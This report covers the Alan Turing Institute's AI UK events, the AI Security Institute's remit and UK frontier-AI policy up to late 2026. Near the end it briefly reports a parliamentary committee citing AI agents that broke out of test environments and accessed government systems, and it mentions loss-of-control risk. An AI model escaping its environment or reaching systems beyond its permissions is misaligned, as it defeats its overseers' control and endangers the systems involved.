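The organisers did not build the event around the concerns raised at Bletchley. The University of Bristol's advance notice, *AI UK 2024* (2024), advertised the latest thinking on topics including fundamental AI, digital twins (computer models of real objects or systems), and algorithmic bias and ethics. On the Alan Turing Institute's podcast, the producer, Lilian Hughes, described the opening session as a positive vision of AI that differed from "the fear you sometimes hear about existential risk", the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. She wanted people to be curious about the technology.

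The opening featured the artist Jake Elwes and a group of drag performers. Elwes said on the podcast that he had once been interested in whether machines could have agency or consciousness, but now cared more about who builds AI, whose data they use and how it affects people today. He used drag to push image-generating systems away from the norms they reproduce and to show where they fail. His subject was bias, which the first AI UK had covered under "safe and ethical AI".

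In a backstage interview, Michael Wooldridge, a Turing researcher who chaired a session on large language models, named two risks to watch over the coming year. One was disinformation, in a year when more than a billion people would have the chance to vote. Fake news stories were beginning to appear, and people were also dismissing genuine stories as the work of AI, which he said researchers had not anticipated. The other was employment, where the first effects of language models were becoming visible in some sectors.

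There was a good case for concentrating on harms like these, because researchers could already observe them and public bodies could already act on them. For example, British law required many digital political advertisements to carry the promoter's name and address, including those made by AI. Audience members could also test a speaker's argument against their own experience. At a session on public sector productivity, someone challenged the Turing's researchers about job losses. According to the Leeds account, the researchers answered that AI could reduce unpaid overtime and paperwork, and that their findings did not support having fewer staff.

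A discussion of present harms also covers people who can be overlooked in a debate about future models. Mophat Okinyi of the African Content Moderators Union spoke in a session on the labour behind AI. An attendee from Leeds learned there that, to make chatbots safe for users, companies outsource the "detoxifying" of training material to workers in developing countries, and that this work can leave them with psychological scars.

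AISI focused on advanced models for a different reason. Developers do not always know what a model can do until they test it, so a government that waits for visible harm may learn of a dangerous ability too late. In 2023 the companies that built the most advanced models ran most of the tests themselves, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret information, for example about weapons, which only a government can provide. A university or a council could study bias in a recruitment tool, but it could not easily run these tests.

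The weak point was uncertainty about both the risk and the tests. The government acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely AI systems were to escape human control, and AISI warned in its founding document that evaluators could underestimate what a model can do. The possibility of underestimation makes a reassuring result less valuable, but it is also a reason to improve the tests. One specialist institute cost little compared with the harm it was meant to help prevent.

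The two agendas overlapped more than the opening session at AI UK might suggest. AISI planned to test models for bias, manipulation and their effects on democracy, as well as for loss of control. The government named the Turing as one of the organisations whose work on those social effects AISI would build on.

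## Security and defence sessions in 2024, the 2025 edition and its aftermath

The 2024 edition had at least three sessions on defence and security: "The Secret Session", "AI and the Battlefield of the Future" and "Autonomous Cyber Defence". Lilian Hughes, the event's producer, said on the Alan Turing Institute's podcast that she wanted people from outside the field to hear such talks, though specialists could also come and contribute.

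"The Secret Session" was a conversation between Tim Watson, who directed the Turing's defence and security programme, and Steven Meers of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Ifeanyi Chukwu, who reported on the event for the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics, wrote that Meers described the ethical development of tools to support service personnel and presented peace as their main goal. Meers did not discuss specific projects, for security reasons. Chukwu found the talk reassuring, but listeners who don't know the projects cannot check whether they follow the principles Meers described.

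In a podcast interview, Meers gave slightly more concrete examples, none of which involved a weapon choosing its own target. Meers said AI could give commanders better information for difficult decisions, make sense of the huge amounts of data that surveillance produces, and help people check where online information comes from.

That harder case came up in "AI and the Battlefield of the Future". In a short summary of the talk, Lord Sarfraz lists prohibiting AI in nuclear command, the need for a clear definition of autonomous weapons, and keeping humans in control among its subjects. A ban on autonomous weapons would depend on that definition, which could be broad enough to cover existing defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, or so narrow that it misses a drone whose operator approves targets without time to examine them. The summary does not include a definition.

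Only the title of "Autonomous Cyber Defence" survives. Visitors could also discuss cyber defence in a workshop by building Lego models. The Defence AI Centre and Dstl demonstrated a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated imitation of a person. A face on a screen repeated a visitor's words within seconds, with an expression that matched the visitor's tone of voice. According to the Leeds account, the system had no camera and inferred the emotion from sound.

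### AISI's new name

On 14 February 2025, a month before the next AI UK, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". AISI concentrated on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which Kyle said his department dealt with elsewhere.

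Kyle's account fits the tests the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published better than it fits the institute's founding document. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported on cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and on how well safeguards worked. But the founding document had also promised tests for bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. The government had now publicly moved bias out of AISI's remit.

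AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office. It was to work with Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Secrecy makes sense for findings that could help someone build a weapon, but it also prevents independent researchers from judging the quality of the tests.

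AISI remained interested in models that escape human control. Kyle cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The new name gave AISI no legal power over developers.

### Security sessions at the 2025 edition

AI UK returned to the Queen Elizabeth II Centre on 17 and 18 March 2025. The Alan Turing Institute's *Find your way around AI UK 2025* contains the full programme, including seven stage sessions on security, openness or standards.

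| Session | Time | Stage | Written evidence besides the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an immune system for critical national infrastructure | 17 March, 10:00 | Conversation | Attendee's account |
| AI openness in the age of Deep Seek's R1 | 17 March, 10:00 | Research | Attendee's account |
| Evaluating malicious generative AI capabilities | 17 March, 16:00 | Research | Turing report with the same title |
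| The future of warfare in the AI age | 18 March, 10:00 | Conversation | Advance description; attendee's account of the defence sessions |
| Keynote: Alex van Someren | 18 March, 14:00 | Conversation, in person only | None |
| A fireside chat with a senior National Security leader | 18 March, 16:00 | Conversation, in person only | None |
| Standardisation and the future of AI assurance | 18 March, 16:00 | Research | Agenda of the standards summit |

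The best first-hand source is the Jean Golding Institute's *JGI reflects on AI UK 2025*, in which seven people from the University of Bristol describe what they saw. One of them, Richard Lane, found the sessions on defence and infrastructure among the more grounded and practical. The infrastructure panel discussed systems that can detect an attack, adapt to it and recover, and ways to prevent attacks. Speakers also recognised that purely technical solutions have limits and that long-term planning, better feedback and attention to how people behave are needed. Engineers taking this approach assume that some attacks will succeed and try to limit the damage, which is a different idea of safety from the one in AISI's tests.

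The advance description in the Alan Turing Institute's *The future of warfare in the AI age* promised a discussion of the ethics of autonomous technology, cooperation between humans and AI, and tools for analysts, and raised the question of whether "truly intelligent weaponry" was a realistic prospect. Lane's account, which treats the defence sessions together, is more mundane. He heard a clear emphasis on improving back-office systems and speeding up decisions, along with questions about oversight and accountability. The need for regulation and clear ethical standards came up throughout. Speed and oversight can conflict, since an officer who must decide faster has less time to question a machine's advice. Lane did not record how the speakers would resolve this.

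No known account describes the session on malicious uses of generative AI. But the Turing had published a report, *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, in 2024, and two of the four people who wrote it, Ardi Janjeva and Anna Gausen, were on the event's speaker list. The report draws on published research and input from government practitioners to forecast when generative AI could sharply increase the risks to society. It recommends assessing criminals' readiness to adopt the technology and the barriers they face, as well as the technology itself. For example, a model that writes perfect scam emails may change little if a gang's main difficulty is moving the stolen money.

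CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* applies similar reasoning to testing, and recommends that evaluators combine tests of models with intelligence about how malicious people operate. A laboratory can find out what a model can do, but police and intelligence agencies know more about who would use it. AISI's partnership with the Home Office offered one way to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

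The session on openness took its title from R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Outside researchers can study such a model closely, but its developer cannot recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous ability. The surviving account, by Emmanouil Tranos, is about open government code instead. Tranos was struck when one speaker, Laura Gilbert, suggested that government bodies should publish the code they develop so that the public can scrutinise it. Tranos also mentioned a company reselling such code to the government as a packaged product, but called this a "fallacy", so it is unclear whether this happened.

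On a panel about the future of British research, Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge questioned the direction of AI research more broadly, and was particularly critical of the funding and support for artificial general intelligence. According to Patty Holley of Bristol, he wanted researchers to work with communities to identify real problems, and gave the example of mobile AI systems that support farmers in the Global South. This is a good argument about how to spend a limited British research budget, but it is less useful for deciding how to protect the country from very capable models, because foreign companies can build them whatever the UK funds.

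The two talks marked "in person only" had the closest links to the intelligence world. The programme listed Van Someren, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, as the speaker for one and did not name the speaker for the other. No known source gives the subject of either talk or confirms that it took place. The organisers applied the same restriction to a session with child speakers, so it does not prove that the material was sensitive. Hughes had wanted people from outside the field to hear these discussions, but the restriction excluded those watching from home.

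Visitors could also join a two-hour hackathon on defending satellites from cyberattacks, or a workshop called "Risks and resilience for AI shaped futures". The Laboratory for AI Security Research, one of AISI's new partners, had a demonstration stand. Jack Rayner of PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, was the only person on the Alan Turing Institute's speaker list whose job title included "AI safety".

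### Ministers, officials and the standards summit

The speaker list includes one minister, Feryal Clark of DSIT. The Jean Golding Institute's *University of Bristol demonstrations at AI UK* confirms that Clark attended. It describes a visit on the first day to the stand for the Isambard-AI supercomputer, where the minister was keen to handle a chip identical to those in the machine and to discuss possible uses for its waste heat. No known source records a speech by Clark.

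Nobody else on the list is from DSIT, and none of the entries are from AISI. Other parts of government are better represented, with entries for Dstl, UK Space Command and a "Peter H" of the NCSC, though the list does not link him to the unnamed leader's talk. The list omits Lawrence and Gilbert, whom the Bristol attendees heard speak, so it is incomplete and only moderate evidence that AISI stayed away from the public stages.

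AISI did appear on the agenda of another event in the same building, the first Global Summit of the AI Standards Hub, the Turing's partnership on technical standards. The summit took place on the ground floor on the same two days. Attendance was by invitation, but the organisers later put recordings online. The Hub's *Global Summit 2025* lists a keynote by another DSIT minister, Baroness Jones, on the government's AI priorities and the role of digital standards in international governance. Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who led DSIT's work on AI assurance, was due to join a panel on measurement.

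AISI's director, Ollie Ilott, was due to speak on the second day about who should develop good practice for foundation models. The other panellists came from standards and industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, which works on the safety of advanced AI. Standards committees and safety institutes had largely worked separately, and the organisers wanted to see where the two could cooperate. A later panel was to include experts from Japan's AI Safety Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

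The summit and AI UK probably shared their final session. The summit's closing panel and AI UK's session on assurance and international standards both began at 16:00 on 18 March, and all five of the panel's speakers also appear on AI UK's list. Most of the discussion of frontier AI still took place at the summit, which was held downstairs for invited guests and where the head of the body that tested the most powerful models was due to speak. Members of the public with AI UK tickets could attend sessions upstairs on warfare and infrastructure.

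### The promised law on powerful models

According to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, was more cautious. ThePrint reported that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those companies.

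No bill had followed by the next King's Speech, in May 2026, which did not mention one either. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the government had chosen to include AI in reforms of particular sectors. For example, the Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for facial recognition, and the Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled "sandboxes". Sandboxes can help companies bring products to market safely, but they do not oblige developers to let anyone examine frontier models.

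Ministers said more about frontier AI that autumn. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise a government AI Taskforce on security. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. Four days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the government's position at Imperial College London in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported new pledges and questioned whether they went far enough. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credited AISI with keeping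 Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but said its position was becoming more delicate as calls for regulation grew.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then identified ten gaps in the law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. One is that there is no statutory power to obtain access to a model, so AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and a power to stop dangerous activity. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, a problem with openly released models such as R1.

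The previous government had raised some of these problems in February 2024, including when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. Ministers wanted to wait until they understood the risks better, but by November 2026 the committee could cite AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. That weakens the case for relying on voluntary measures, although it does not settle what a law should require. In early December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the first King's Speech, the UK still had no law of the kind Labour had promised.

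### Pressure on the Turing

*Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (Nevett and Kleinman, 2025) reported on 4 July 2025 that Peter Kyle had written to the institute to say that defence and security should be at the core of its work. According to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, Kyle wrote that current non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus and strengthen the country's own AI capabilities. The letter came about three and a half months after AI UK 2025, so it does not explain the security sessions there. The institute had already made defence and national security one of its three priorities, alongside the environment and health.

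Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported staff allegations that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. On 15 August the institute agreed to do more on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. Three weeks later its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would leave, saying it was the right time for new leadership (Times Higher Education, *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, 2025). A member of staff quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* thought one resignation would not be enough, because other senior people had been in post since before Innes arrived.

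UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that is the institute's main funder, wanted further changes. It commissioned a midterm review that found scientific excellence but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also asked the institute to bring back external scientific advice and agree how to measure value for money. The Guardian's *UK’s Leading AI Research Institute Told to Make ‘Significant’ Changes* (2026), published on 3 April, adds that a watchdog had reminded the board of its legal duties. The institute was to produce a plan by September 2026 for independent assessment.

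There is a sensible case for the new mission, because companies have little reason to share defence research with the public sector, and a publicly funded institute with too many aims may not do any of them well. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks* describes a planned programme to protect energy, transport and utilities. This programme continues the practical work that Lane heard about at AI UK. The new mission is likely to reduce other work, such as helping councils use AI fairly, which AISI does not do either. The institute's 2026 description for London Tech Week still named the environment as a focus, but not health.

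By October 2026 the institute had a new chief executive, George Williamson. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported his argument that the UK needs its own AI because a foreign supplier could cut off access. This is a real risk for a hospital or an army that depends on a foreign model. But a British model could be just as unreliable or easy to misuse, so the UK would still need the tests and rules under discussion since 2021.

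### Was there an AI UK in 2026?

AI UK probably did not take place in 2026, but no known source confirms this. In July 2026 the home page of the Alan Turing Institute's event website still promoted the 2025 edition and said that staff were working on videos of its sessions. The registration page had shown no new edition in June. There is no known announcement, programme or attendee's account for 2026, whereas universities had advertised or reported on every earlier edition. The institute is not known to have said that it had cancelled, postponed or ended the event.

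Related events still went ahead or were planned. The standards summit moved to Glasgow and took place on 16 and 17 March 2026, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026*. C2D3's *AI for Science* advertised a one-day conference by the Turing's Fundamental Research team at the Royal Society in London on 31 March, with safety, interpretability and reliability among its topics. The conference was for researchers and practitioners, and its programme was much narrower than AI UK's.
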